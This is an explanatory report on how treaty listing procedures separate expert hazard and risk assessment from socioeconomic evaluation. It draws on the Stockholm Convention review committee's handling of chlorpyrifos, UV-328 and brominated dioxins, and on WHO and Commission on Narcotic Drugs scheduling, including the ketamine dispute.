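# Separating hazard assessment from socioeconomic evaluation in treaty listing procedures

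## Hazard, risk and socioeconomic value in listing decisions

Many international treaties rely on a list. The main text sets out what states must do about a class of things, such as toxic chemicals, narcotic drugs or the ingredients of weapons, and a separate part names the specific items. Listing means adding an item to that part, so that the treaty's controls apply to it.

A proposal to list an item under a treaty raises the questions of how dangerous the item is and what people would lose by giving it up. Under some treaties, a committee of experts answers the first question before anyone takes up the second. Other treaties consider both together or bar the second altogether. The order matters because a manufacturer who stands to lose a market has good reason to dispute the toxicology, and a government that wants to protect the manufacturer may prefer a finding of low danger to admitting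 openly that it is putting sales before health. Negotiators would face the same choice in a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) that controlled named capabilities, meaning particular things an AI system can do. No such treaty exists, so most of the experience comes from chemicals, drugs and other items that have been controlled for longer.

### What a listing does

The list is usually in an annex, which drug control treaties call a schedule. An annex is as much a part of the treaty as the articles are. According to the definition on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental agreements, any reference to a convention includes its annexes unless the text provides otherwise.

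States put lists in annexes because lists need to change more often than duties do. By default in treaty law, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, and national ratification can take years. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which covers persistent organic pollutants (toxic chemicals that break down slowly and build up in living things), allows its lists to be changed faster than its main text. An amendment to the main text enters into force only after three fourths of the parties have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify. A change to the lists of chemicals takes effect one year after the parties receive formal notice, except for parties that have opted out or declared that they will ratify such changes one by one.

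The effect of a listing depends on the annex. *Key provisions of the Stockholm Convention*, a summary by the Pacific islands' environmental organisation SPREP, says parties must prohibit or eliminate the production, use, import and export of chemicals in Annex A, apart from some trade under strict conditions, and restrict the production and use of those in Annex B. A party can also register a specific exemption, which is a permitted use of a listed chemical (called a derogation in EU law). A listing under the Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals, starts a procedure in which importing countries state in advance whether they will accept shipments, but it does not ban the chemical. Rotterdam's rules on consent to amendments are stricter, though, because a party has a year to reject a change to the other annexes but has no such right for Annex III, the list of chemicals.

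If a listing ends production everywhere, the decision to list is also a decision about jobs, prices and lost uses. Much of the economic argument can wait if the listing only triggers paperwork or if exemptions are easy to get. *Article 10* of the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, in the edition published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), limits annexes to scientific, technical and administrative matters. Adding the name of a widely used chemical fits within those limits, even though it can close an industry.

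### An invented substance

Hazard is the capacity of a thing to cause harm, regardless of actual exposure or use. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm under actual or expected exposure or use. *The Second Report on Harmonisation of Risk Assessment Procedures*, from the European Commission's Scientific Steering Committee, makes the same distinction, and *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* similarly defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer. Experts who assess only hazard and experts who also assess risk can reach conclusions that seem contradictory, which partly explains the disagreement over the weedkiller glyphosate.

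Tervane is an imaginary solvent with three uses. It causes liver cancer, so it is a hazard however it is used. Each milligram a person takes in per day raises their yearly chance of cancer by 1 in 100,000.

| Use | People who take it in | Intake (mg per person per day) | Expected cancers a year | Value of the use a year | Extra cost of a substitute a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed degreasing machines | 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | $30 million | $20 million |
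| Household cleaning spray | 5 million | 2 | 100 | $400 million | $50 million |
| Lining for water mains | 5 million | 2 | 100 | $5 billion | $3 billion |

The expected number of cancers is the number of people times the intake times the potency. For the spray, that is 5,000,000 × 2 × 0.00001, or 100 a year. Tervane is just as hazardous in the sealed machines, but there it causes one cancer in 5,000 years. The spray and the water mains carry the same serious risk and differ only in their economics.

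Socioeconomic evaluation assesses what society would gain and lose by controlling an item, including lost uses and available alternatives. A ban costs users either the value of the use or the extra cost of a substitute, whichever is less, because nobody pays more for a substitute than the use is worth to them. Banning the spray therefore costs $50 million a year, or $500,000 for each cancer avoided. Relining the water mains costs $30 million for each cancer avoided, and removing tervane from the sealed machines costs $100 billion. Whether $30 million is too much is a value judgement that more toxicology will not settle.

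A treaty that lists tervane without exemptions covers all three uses. A complete ban costs $3.07 billion a year and prevents 200 cancers. A ban that exempts the mains and the machines costs $50 million and prevents 100.

An alternative is any substitute product, process or practice that does the same job, and it may be harmful too. If the substitute spray has a fifth of tervane's potency and people take in the same amount, it will cause 20 cancers a year, and the ban will prevent 80 rather than 100. Somebody has to study the substitute's toxicity to find that out, so a comparison of alternatives, which looks like economics, includes some hazard assessment.

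### The 1983 report

The standard statement of the separation is in the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book. The Council is the operating arm of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. Congress requested the study after disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. A committee of 14 worked on it from October 1981 to January 1983. Its members came from universities, industry, government, a trade union and elsewhere.

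The idea of separating scientific assessment from policy decisions was already in circulation. *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, the third chapter of the National Academies' report, revisits a 1975 proposal for a "science court", in which impartial scientists would hear both sides of a technical dispute and give no policy advice. A 1978 report from the White House science office divided regulation into two stages, the first to characterise the risk and the second to evaluate the regulatory options. Representative William Wampler's 1980 bill would have created a council of 15 full-time scientists whose rulings would bind the regulatory agencies. The American Industrial Health Council wanted a panel whose findings would stand unless someone rebutted them. In one small trial, the Food and Drug Administration let a board of three independent scientists hear the safety dispute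 over the sweetener aspartame. The process took more than a year, and the agency's commissioner then rejected the board's conclusion that aspartame should not go on the market.

The National Academies committee defined risk assessment as the use of the factual base to define the health effects of exposure to hazardous materials and situations. Risk management is the weighing of policy alternatives, where the results of the assessment meet engineering data and social, economic and political concerns. An assessment contains some or all of four steps:

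1. Hazard identification determines whether a chemical causes a particular health effect. (Tervane causes liver cancer.)
2. Dose-response assessment determines how the probability of the effect changes with the size of the exposure. (A 1 in 100,000 chance a year for each daily milligram.)
3. Exposure assessment determines how much people take in, before or after controls. (Five million users of the spray, at 2 milligrams a day.)
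4. Risk characterization describes the nature and often the size of the risk, with its uncertainty. (About 100 cancers a year from the spray, if the earlier figures hold.)

The value of the spray and the price of its substitute appear nowhere in the four steps. They belong to management.

The committee did not think this made assessment purely scientific. Evidence about low doses in humans is usually limited, so assessors have to choose how to extrapolate, for instance from animals given high doses to people exposed to low ones. Tervane's straight-line potency, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose, is one such choice. If the solvent did no harm below 5 milligrams a day, all three uses would be safe and the estimate of 200 cancers would fall to zero. The committee called such choices risk assessment policy. It held that they differ from the economic choices made in risk management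 because they generally apply to all assessments of similar health effects and do not depend on what happens to one product.

The National Academies committee made modest recommendations about institutions. It first recommended that regulatory agencies maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and considering what to do about them. But it declined to recommend any particular organisational arrangement, and it advised against moving risk assessment into an organisation completely separate from the regulators. It had surveyed American agencies and found no clear evidence that separating the staff who did each task kept management considerations out of the science. It thought the basic problem was missing data, which a reorganisation would not supply. It instead recommended written assessments, non-binding review by independent scientists, and uniform guidelines on extrapolation.

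All of this concerned domestic agencies. The committee considered studying other countries' procedures but decided that political institutions differed too much for the findings to carry over. That is also a reason for care in applying this work to treaties, where delegates of many governments make the decisions rather than the head of an agency with its own scientists.

The scheme nevertheless spread beyond the United States. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* (2003), which govern the international body that sets food standards, contain the same four steps, with "hazard characterization" in place of dose-response assessment. They go further than the American committee by requiring a "functional separation" of risk assessment and risk management. Expert bodies convened by the UN's food and health agencies have primary responsibility for the assessment,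 while the Commission and its subsidiary bodies manage the risk. Risk management includes considering economic consequences, feasibility and alternative options. The managers still influence the science, because they set the risk assessment policy in advance, in consultation with the assessors. In the United States, a National Academies committee concluded in 2009 that the 1983 framework should stay in use. The more recent *Review of human health exposure assessment frameworks in the United States* still treats the four steps as essential, although current guidance adds planning and scoping before them.

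### Reasons for and against separation

Supporters of separating the stages argue mainly that it guards against bias. A regulator who already wants to ban or spare a substance may skew the risk estimate to fit. According to critics whose complaints the National Academies committee collected, agencies that expect a court challenge also tend to overstate the risks they regulate and understate those they leave alone. Even an unbiased assessment can lose credibility, and the decision based on it may lose legitimacy, if people believe that economics influenced the science. Separation may also help the public understand the risk, because people who hear only an agency's decision tend to infer the size of the risk from the severity of the measure, which may rest on quite different grounds. The Codex Alimentarius Commission justifies its own separation rule as a way to protect the integrity of the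 science, avoid confusion over who does what, and reduce conflicts of interest.

Opponents answer that moving assessors to a separate body does not remove policy judgments from the assessment. Someone still has to decide how cautious to be where data run out, and a separate body would make that choice without answering to voters. They also argue that the work requires a back-and-forth, because assessors have to know which controls are under discussion before they can estimate the remaining exposure, and decision makers need assessors to tell them how certain the estimates are. A separate body is likely to keep its own timetable and delay decisions, and an agency that sends out all its assessments may in time lose the staff who could interpret them. Later critics have similarly argued that an assessment prepared without regard to the options under discussion can be of little use to decision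 makers.

### Four questions for comparing procedures

In a two-stage procedure, experts complete the hazard assessment before the socioeconomic evaluation can affect the listing decision. The expert stage is usually called hazard assessment, even where it also covers risk. Actual procedures depart from the two-stage pattern at different points, and four questions help identify where.

1. Who assesses? The expert body is the committee that assesses and recommends but does not decide. Its members may be independent scientists or government nominees, with or without ties to industry. The 1983 committee would have let industry scientists review assessments, but not of substances in which they or their employers had a substantial interest.
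2. Does the finding bind? Wampler's council would have had the last word on the science. The industry proposal gave its panel only a presumption of being right. Codex managers should base their decisions on the risk assessment, but they may also take other legitimate factors into account where appropriate. A finding can also bind in one direction, if a negative one ends the matter and a positive one merely lets the proposal go forward.
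3. Where do economic value and alternatives enter? They may come in during the expert stage, after it, only through exemptions, or not at all. The two need not enter together, because a search for alternatives calls for toxicologists as well as economists.
4. Who decides, and by what majority? The deciding body is the political organ that adopts or rejects the listing, often a conference of the parties, which is the meeting of all member states. Where it acts by consensus, one government with an industry to protect can block a listing whatever the experts found. Where it votes, that government can lose, and what matters to it then is whether it may opt out.

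## Persistent organic pollutants under the Stockholm Convention

Under Article 8 of the Stockholm Convention, the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee first decides whether a chemical does enough harm to need worldwide control, and only then studies what control would cost. The same 31 members do both. Governments nominate them, the conference of the parties appoints them, and they sit as individual experts. Officials, manufacturers and campaigners may attend and speak as observers but cannot vote. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows UN environmental talks, counted 109 observers and 30 members at the 2025 meeting (*21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, 2025).

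### From nomination to decision

1. A party nominates a chemical and submits the evidence that Annex D calls for. The treaty's secretariat checks that the file is complete.
2. The committee screens the nomination against the criteria in Annex D. The chemical must persist (for example, with a half-life of more than two months in water or six months in soil), build up in living things (for example, to more than 5,000 times its concentration in the surrounding water), travel long distances, and be capable of harming people or the environment.
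3. If the chemical passes, the committee writes a risk profile under Annex E. The profile covers the chemical's sources, its toxicity, its behaviour in the environment, the levels that monitoring has found, and the exposure that results from long-distance transport.
4. The committee then decides whether this transport is likely to lead to significant harm to health or the environment, "such that global action is warranted". Lack of full scientific certainty does not prevent a positive finding.
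5. After a positive finding, the committee gathers information on costs, uses and alternatives and writes a risk management evaluation under Annex F.
6. The committee recommends whether the conference should list the chemical, in which annex, and with what exemptions.
7. The conference decides. It must take due account of the recommendation and act in a precautionary manner, but it may depart from what the committee proposed. If it cannot reach consensus, a three-fourths majority is enough.

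Screening under Annex D deals mainly with hazard in the strict sense, because most of the criteria concern properties of the chemical itself. The risk profile under Annex E adds exposure, so it assesses risk. Annex E covers production and use only as sources of release, and neither annex covers the cost of a ban. The first stage still involves a policy judgement, because no annex defines how large an effect must be to count as significant or specifies how much evidence makes harm "likely".

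If the committee makes a negative finding at step 2 or step 4, it sets the proposal aside, although the country that made the proposal can ask it to reconsider and eventually appeal to the conference. A positive finding only moves the proposal to the next step. The committee tries to reach consensus and may vote by a two-thirds majority as a last resort. It had to vote on the insecticide endosulfan at the screening, risk profile and risk management stages.

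### The second stage

Annex F tells the committee to consider the full range of control options and to allow for the differing capabilities of the parties. Its list of considerations is indicative, so the committee may add others:

- how well and how efficiently each control would reduce the risk, including its technical feasibility and its costs to health and the environment;
- alternative products and processes, with their feasibility, cost, effectiveness, risk, availability and accessibility;
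- good and bad effects on society, including effects on health, farming, biodiversity, the economy and sustainable development;
- waste and disposal, in particular old pesticide stocks and contaminated sites;
- access to information and public education, countries' capacity for control and monitoring, and any national or regional controls already in place.

The risk of the alternatives belongs on the list because a substitute can also be a persistent organic pollutant. When the committee reviewed substitutes for UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics and coatings from sunlight, the Chinese member Jianxin Hu pointed out that many of them might be persistent organic pollutants too. Something similar had already happened with chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals. Alaska Community Action on Toxics, a campaign group, told the committee that producers had moved to medium-chain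 versions once the conference listed the short-chain ones. The conference has since listed the medium-chain versions too.

Because the same committee handles both stages, it can use what it learned from the risk profile in the socioeconomic evaluation. The drawback is that when members decide whether "global action is warranted", they know they will soon discuss bans and can guess which industries a ban would affect. Article 8 separates the two stages in time but, unlike the functional separation in the Codex food standards, does not assign them to different people.

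### Annexes and exemptions

Annex A lists chemicals that parties must eliminate, and Annex B lists those they must restrict. Annex C covers chemicals that form unintentionally, such as dioxins from burning waste, and parties must minimise their release. A chemical can be in more than one annex.

Most of the economic bargaining is over exemptions. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the conference has listed all 22 chemicals that the committee has recommended. No government has kept one off the lists on economic grounds, though many have won permission to continue using one. A specific exemption normally expires after five years unless the listing sets another date or the conference extends it. Annex B also allows "acceptable purposes", which have no fixed end date.

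Annex A covers PFOA, an industrial chemical, and its related compounds, but until 2036 at the latest it lets manufacturers use one of these compounds, perfluorooctyl iodide, to make perfluorooctyl bromide for pharmaceuticals. A drug industry federation told the committee in 2025 that makers of inhalers for asthma and chronic lung disease use about 15 tonnes of the bromide a year, and that less than 6 grams of the iodide escapes into the environment. This resembles the case of tervane in sealed machines, where the hazard is real but exposure is tiny and a ban would be expensive. The committee is reviewing whether the exemption is still needed.

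The insecticide DDT is the best-known case of a hazard that governments accepted because they judged a use to be vital. It was one of the 12 chemicals in the original 2001 treaty, so the negotiators decided how to list it before the committee existed. They put it in Annex B because some countries relied on it against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, a reason that did not require anyone to understate its toxicity. Parties may still make and use DDT to control disease-carrying insects, in line with World Health Organization guidelines, where they have no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. The conference reviews the continued need for DDT at least every three years, and the committee studied alternatives in 2011.

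Economic considerations can also affect how a listing defines what it covers. The 2025 listing of medium-chain chlorinated paraffins applies to mixtures that contain more than 3 percent of them by weight. Several committee members recalled that the conference chose this figure to make the amendment easier to ratify, and the Japanese member, Kazuhide Kimbara, said it reflected what production processes could technically achieve. A health-based limit might have been much lower; Alaska Community Action on Toxics wants 0.1 percent.

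The Convention has no counterpart to the ozone treaty's test for essential uses. An American observer reminded the committee in both 2022 and 2025 that parties need not show that a use is critical, and added in 2025 that they need not justify an exemption at all. In her view, the long-run aim was to "turn off the tap", and the committee should worry less about small remaining uses. A South African observer instead wanted a rule requiring anyone who asks for an exemption to present evidence that they have assessed several alternatives.

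### Chlorpyrifos

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that farmers use on many crops. The European Union nominated it in 2021, and the committee agreed in January 2022 that it met the Annex D criteria. Problems arose with the risk profile in September 2022, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *18th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2022) describes in detail.

Caren Rauert, the German member who drafted the profile, reported very high toxicity to aquatic wildlife. Monitoring had found chlorpyrifos in polar bears, ringed seals and human breast milk. Other members objected on several grounds:

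- Ved Prakash Mishra, from India, doubted that a substance with a half-life of 14 hours in air could travel far, and said nobody had shown how it reached remote areas.
- Salah Soliman, from Egypt, thought it misleading to compare its presence in the environment with that of pollutants that had been out of use for years. He said the levels in remote regions were of no significance for health or the environment.
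- Kimbara cited a Japanese study that had found no build-up in living things.
- John Mumbo, from Kenya, mentioned a study there in which the compound disappeared in less than 30 days.

CropLife International, which represents pesticide makers, called the evidence on build-up speculative. Observers from the United States, Russia, China and India also had doubts about the data.

Some of these objections reopened the screening stage. The 14-hour figure is well short of the two-day half-life in air that Annex D gives as an indicator of long-distance travel, but Annex D also accepts measurements from places far from any source. Timo Seppälä of Finland and Christina Tolfsen of Norway found those measurements convincing because the chemical had turned up where there was no local source.

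By the last day nobody on the committee disputed that chlorpyrifos was toxic, and its decision recorded that the screening criteria had been met. Members still disagreed about the risk to people and wildlife far from the fields, because Annex E requires a link between long-range transport and significant harm. The committee put off deciding for a year and asked for more information on that link. The Inuit Circumpolar Council, which represents Arctic peoples, objected that the treaty does not require full certainty. Hu replied in effect that the precautionary approach would let through every chemical that reached the Annex E stage.

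The committee adopted the risk profile for chlorpyrifos in October 2023 and recommended listing in September 2024, and the conference added the chemical to Annex A in spring 2025. Postponing the profile from 2022 to 2023 probably did not delay the listing, since the conference meets only every two years. If the committee had adopted the profile in 2022, it could not have finished the risk management evaluation until October 2023, after that year's conference. Two other groups of chemicals whose profiles the committee adopted on time in 2022 also had to wait until 2025.

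More changed at the last step, when the conference listed chlorpyrifos, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins and the long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids (part of the PFAS family) with specific exemptions beyond those the committee had recommended. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, most of the extra uses that parties requested were ones the committee either had not known about when it made its recommendations or had examined and judged unnecessary.

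The conference overruled its experts on the second stage of the review when it added exemptions that the committee had judged unnecessary, as Article 8 entitles it to do. The committee's chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, called extra exemptions the prerogative of the parties. IPEN, an international network of campaign groups, said governments had added many of them "just in case". The South African observer said it had looked as if the conference was undoing the committee's work.

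### An exemption after listing

UV-328 shows what can happen when a use is missing from the evaluation. In 2022 the committee recommended listing it in Annex A with exemptions for motor vehicles, blood-collection tubes, some industrial coatings, film for display screens, and photographic paper. Spare parts for cars and certain machines and instruments could contain it until 2044 or the end of the product's service life, whichever came first. The aerospace industry's international association told the same meeting that UV-328 was used in a few critical applications, that companies were working on replacements, and that the industry did not need an exemption.

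The conference listed UV-328 in 2023. In 2025 it reopened the listing and added an exemption for aerospace sealants, which the committee did not review. When Mumbo asked afterwards whether members would discuss the exemption, Dawson said that the conference had given them no mandate and had already amended the annex.

The aircraft makers probably did not know what was in their sealants. If the industry had planned to get around the experts, it would hardly have told them in 2022 that it needed nothing. Several members still feared that this would set a precedent. One long-serving member wondered whether a lack of information from users had also led the committee to the wrong conclusions about Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant listed in 2023, and the chlorinated paraffins.

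The committee discussed this weakness at length in 2025. The committee depends on parties and observers for Annex F information, and governments depend on companies that often do not have it. A car has up to 9,000 components, and the firms that make the chemicals and parts may not disclose what is in them until a law requires it. Aerospace companies had to look for chlorinated paraffins under 82 registry numbers. An Irish observer said that the semiconductor industry knew of the reviews of UV-328 and Dechlorane Plus but learned only late, from a supplier, that it was using both. Some sectors, such as defence, were slow to provide information, and some governments looked into their own uses only after the committee had made its recommendation. Seppälä also recalled a case in which the evaluation left out data that industry had sent.

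Xuezhi Xiao, who had succeeded Hu as the Chinese member, thought this kind of uncertainty explained some of the "just in case" requests, because a government that does not know whether it needs an exemption has good reason to ask for one.

Members and observers suggested allowing two years for the Annex F stage in difficult cases, simplifying the questionnaire, and contacting trade associations directly. The aerospace association called the present stage too short because its first internal search tends to find many uses, and the number falls only after talks with suppliers. Members from the Netherlands, Germany and Argentina, with observers from Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted to involve industry earlier, during screening or the risk profile. This would improve the economic evidence, but it would also bring the companies with most to lose into closer contact with the experts still deciding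 whether the chemical was dangerous. An early inventory of uses need not affect the finding if the committee does not use it until the second stage. The 2025 meeting set up a working group to redraft the questionnaire and asked for submissions by March 2026.

### The deadlock over brominated dioxins

Brominated dioxins and furans, and their mixed brominated and chlorinated relatives, are by-products that form when people burn or recycle waste carelessly, or when factories make or process plastics containing brominated flame retardants. Switzerland proposed adding them to Annex C, which already lists the chlorinated dioxins, and the committee agreed in 2024 that they met the screening criteria. Several members expected an easy review, since nobody sells these chemicals and the controls would largely be those that parties already apply to chlorinated dioxins.

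Few people had studied these compounds. The group has up to 4,200 possible members, and the drafters had to estimate how toxic many of them were from toxicity data on better-known relatives, a method called read-across. Andreas Buser of Switzerland, who wrote the draft, conceded that the data were fragmented but ranked the worst of the group among the most toxic substances the committee had reviewed. Committee members agreed that the compounds with four to eight halogen atoms met the criteria.

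Xiao, Amit Raj of India and Hassan Azhar of the Maldives nevertheless refused to adopt the risk profile in October 2025. Xiao and Raj wanted a risk quotient, an estimate of the danger the compounds pose as a result of long-range transport. Xiao said he found the evidence of transport and harm to health too weak, though he did not deny either. He pointed out that human cancer studies were missing and said nearby emissions still had to be ruled out as the source. Raj quoted studies stating that little is known about these substances.

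Dawson offered to adopt the profile and revise it later if new evidence required it. Fifteen members spoke in favour. Xiao rejected the offer and opposed any vote, and the committee deferred the matter to 2026. *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025), a press release from the BRS Secretariat, which serves the Stockholm Convention and two related treaties, reports that the experts had agreed that the chemicals met all the criteria for persistent organic pollutants, but not that global controls were warranted.

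A revised risk profile was due for consideration at the meeting of 21 to 25 September 2026. According to the preview in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, members were to decide there whether the new information was enough. Even if it was, the whole risk management evaluation would remain, so IPEN's *Chemical review panel delays action* put any global control later than the 2027 conference. Unlike the chlorpyrifos postponement, this one delayed the process, because a profile adopted in 2025 could have led to a recommendation in 2026, in time for that conference.

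### Scientific doubt and economic interest

IPEN blamed the delay on a few individuals who insisted on more data. Some participants at the 2025 meeting suspected that the data were not the real issue. One way to reduce brominated dioxins is to regulate the flame retardants that give rise to them, which are in many plastics. "Everything plastic is difficult these days," one observer told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Two widely used brominated flame retardants were up for screening at the 2026 meeting, on proposals from Norway and the European Union.

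The objectors' own remarks give some support to this suspicion. While arguing against the risk profile, Xiao added that specific monitoring of these chemicals would be very costly and bring little extra benefit, since existing controls on dioxins already cover them. That may well be true, but it is an Annex F argument and has no bearing on whether the chemicals cause harm. The objectors also did not say clearly what would satisfy them. When the Zambian member, Nosiku Munyinda, asked what further information they needed, Raj referred her to the text of the Convention. The studies he quoted were not in the draft profile, and he had not shown them to the group that spent the week on it.

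The objections to the brominated dioxins profile had some basis in the evidence. Annex E requires that the harm result from long-range transport, and members who supported the profile also noted the shortage of monitoring data. The direct economic stakes were also low, since no company makes brominated dioxins for sale. For chlorpyrifos, the members who doubted the profile in 2022 came from several regions, and the committee adopted it after another year of work. The record does not show whether those members had been protecting their countries' pesticide makers and gave way, or were persuaded by better data.

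The objectors' standard of proof is harder to defend than their reading of the data. Long-serving committee members said it is nearly impossible to demonstrate the whole chain from transport through exposure to effect, and one could recall only one listed pollutant for which the evidence was conclusive. The committee usually judges persistence, bioaccumulation, transport and toxicity separately, and infers that a chemical with all four properties will do harm far from its source. If it had always required proof of the full chain, very few chemicals would be listed. How much proof to require is a matter of what the American committee of 1983 called risk assessment policy, and the Convention already provides that uncertainty alone must not stop a proposal. Objectors who sincerely want more evidence may therefore be asking for more than the treaty requires.

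None of this proves that the doubts were economically motivated. But during screening and the risk profile, a few members can delay a chemical's review without mentioning its economic value, and the habit of deciding by consensus makes this easier. The treaty would have allowed a vote in 2025. With three members against and the rest in favour or abstaining, the profile would have passed.

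## Drug scheduling by the WHO and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs

Two United Nations treaties put drugs under international control. Under both, the World Health Organization (WHO) assesses the science on a drug, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments that meets in Vienna, then decides whether to list, or "schedule", it. This is a firmer separation than under the Stockholm Convention, where one committee carries out both stages. The separation has not settled how far the WHO's findings bind the Commission, and critics have accused the WHO's own experts of letting politics into their 2025 review of the coca leaf.

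The WHO relies on its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, whose members are specialists in fields such as pharmacology, toxicology and psychiatry and do not represent governments. The committee holds a public session before deliberating in closed session. CND Blog's *48th meeting of the WHO Expert Committee on Drug Dependence (ECDD)* (2025) covered the public session for the coca review.

### The 1971 and 1961 rules

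The newer treaty, the United Nations' *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971), covers hallucinogens, stimulants, sedatives and similar drugs. Under Article 2, a proposal goes through these steps:

1. A government or the WHO notifies the UN Secretary-General that a substance may need control.
2. The WHO determines whether the substance can cause dependence and also act on the central nervous system in ways that disturb movement, thinking, behaviour, perception or mood. A substance also qualifies if it lends itself to similar abuse, with similar ill effects, as a drug already on the schedules.
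3. The WHO determines whether people abuse the substance, or are likely to, so much that it creates a "public health and social problem" warranting international control.
4. After positive findings, the WHO sends the Commission an assessment, which covers the extent of abuse, the seriousness of the problem and the drug's usefulness in medicine. It adds any recommendations on control.
5. The Commission decides whether to list the substance, and in which of four schedules. The WHO's assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but the Commission also bears in mind "economic, social, legal, administrative and other factors".

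Step 2 deals with hazard in the strict sense and step 3 with risk. A listing needs the votes of two thirds of the Commission's members (36 of 53), so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. The listing takes full effect after 180 days. A government that cannot apply all the controls because of exceptional circumstances may give notice within that time, but it must still apply minimum controls, including licences for manufacture and trade. Any party can appeal to the UN's Economic and Social Council, which may reverse the decision.

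The older treaty is the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (amended text, 1975), which covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis. Under Article 3, the WHO determines whether a substance is liable to abuse and ill effects similar to those of listed drugs, or is "convertible" into one of them. The Commission "may" then list it "in accordance with the recommendation" of the WHO, which means that it can decline to act but must follow the recommendation if it does act. Article 3 does not mention economic or social factors, but governments can still consider them when voting.

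The Commission has more choice under the 1971 rules. It can accept a recommendation, put the drug in a different schedule, or reject the recommendation entirely, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *International Drug Scheduling* (2026).

| | 1961 Convention | 1971 Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Findings the WHO must make | Abuse and ill effects similar to those of a listed drug, or convertibility into one | Dangerous properties, and a public health and social problem that warrants control |
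| The Commission's choices | Accept or reject the recommendation | Accept it, choose another schedule, or reject it |
| Economic and social factors | Absent from Article 3 | The Commission bears them in mind |
| Majority | More than half of the members present and voting | Two thirds of all members |
| Start of the controls | When a government receives notice | After 180 days, with a partial opt-out |

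Most listings cause no argument. In March 2026 the Commission listed two synthetic opioids and a synthetic cannabinoid, none with a recognised medical use. A United Nations (2026) transcript records one abstention and no votes against any of them. Ghana's delegate said that the authorities there had not detected the drugs and therefore saw no immediate economic or social consequences. The Commission has little to evaluate in the second stage when a substance has no legal market.

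### Medical value in the expert stage

The drug treaties put part of the socioeconomic evaluation in the expert stage by requiring the WHO to report how useful a drug is in medicine.

The 1961 treaty goes further and includes a test of alternatives. Its strictest list, Schedule IV, is for drugs that are particularly liable to abuse and whose dangers are not offset by "substantial therapeutic advantages" that drugs outside Schedule IV lack. The WHO's experts therefore have to compare a drug with the other treatments available. Their reviews also cover industrial use, legal trade and the effects of existing controls, according to *The UN coca leaf review and Indigenous Peoples' rights*, from the Washington Office on Latin America (WOLA), a human rights group.

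It makes sense for the WHO to assess a drug's medical usefulness along with its dangers. Judging whether a drug relieves pain, and whether another would do so as well, requires medical and pharmacological expertise. Losing a medicine because of a listing also harms patients' health, which the WHO exists to protect. The experts have therefore already weighed some benefits against the dangers when they advise the Commission, and governments consider jobs, prices and the cost of enforcement.

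### Ketamine

Ketamine is an anaesthetic that some people take for its hallucinogenic effects. In March 2014 China proposed adding it to Schedule I of the 1971 Convention, the strictest of that treaty's four schedules. According to an analysis from Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute, UN drug officials were increasingly worried about illicit manufacture in East and South-East Asia.

Within a week, the Secretary-General had asked governments for comments on the economic, social, legal and administrative factors, so evidence for the second stage was arriving before the WHO's committee met. The committee reviewed the drug in June 2014 and advised against any international control. The WHO passed on this advice in November.

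The main argument against controlling ketamine was that many patients had no substitute. In *Extended Fact Sheet on ketamine scheduling* (2015), Willem Scholten, a pharmacist and former secretary of the WHO committee, called ketamine the only anaesthetic available for essential surgery in most rural areas of developing countries, where more than 2 billion people live. He explained that surgeons can use it without a reliable power supply, oxygen, or equipment to ventilate and monitor the patient. They cannot use anaesthetic gases in those conditions. Vets also depend on ketamine, so Scholten expected restrictions to affect farming even in rich countries.

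In early March 2015, shortly before the Commission met, China changed its proposal to Schedule IV, the least restrictive schedule under the 1971 treaty. Several governments that had opposed the original proposal were considering this as a compromise. Scholten thought it would still do harm, because many countries merge the treaty schedules into fewer lists and apply the same strict rules to everything on a merged list. He pointed to phenobarbital, a cheap epilepsy medicine that is already in Schedule IV and that many countries restrict. About 80 percent of people with epilepsy in low-income countries do not receive appropriate treatment, though that figure does not separate the effect of drug control from the effects of shortages of doctors, clinics and money. But strict national rules could plausibly reduce access to treatment, so the effect of a listing can depend as much on national law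 as on the schedule the Commission chooses.

### Can the Commission list a drug against the WHO's advice?

The proposal also raised the legal question of whether the Commission could list a substance against the WHO's advice, which the 1971 Convention does not expressly answer. At a meeting in January 2015, some delegates said that the WHO's negative advice prevented the Commission from listing ketamine. Others thought that the Commission could still list it based on the other factors.

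The first view has the support of the official Commentary on the Convention, a guide that the UN published in 1976. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. The drafters intended the treaty to deal only with the abuse of substances that have certain dangerous properties (those in step 2).
2. Whether a substance has these properties is a medical and scientific matter.
3. The WHO's assessment is determinative on medical and scientific matters.
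4. So if the WHO finds that a substance lacks the properties, and therefore recommends against control, the Commission has no authority to list it.

The Commission's secretariat asked the UN's lawyers for advice, and they reached the opposite conclusion in the United Nations' *Legal Opinion from the Office of Legal Affairs* (2015):

1. No provision states what happens after negative advice from the WHO, and none makes that advice binding.
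2. The WHO's assessment does seem to settle the medical and scientific nature of a substance.
3. The Commission must also take into account the economic, social, legal, administrative and other factors, and reach its conclusion on all of them together.
4. Only the Commission can add a substance to a schedule, unless a party appeals to the Economic and Social Council.
5. The Commission has rejected several WHO recommendations to list drugs, so it has not regarded itself as bound.
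6. It can therefore list a substance that the WHO advised against, provided that it has considered all the relevant factors.

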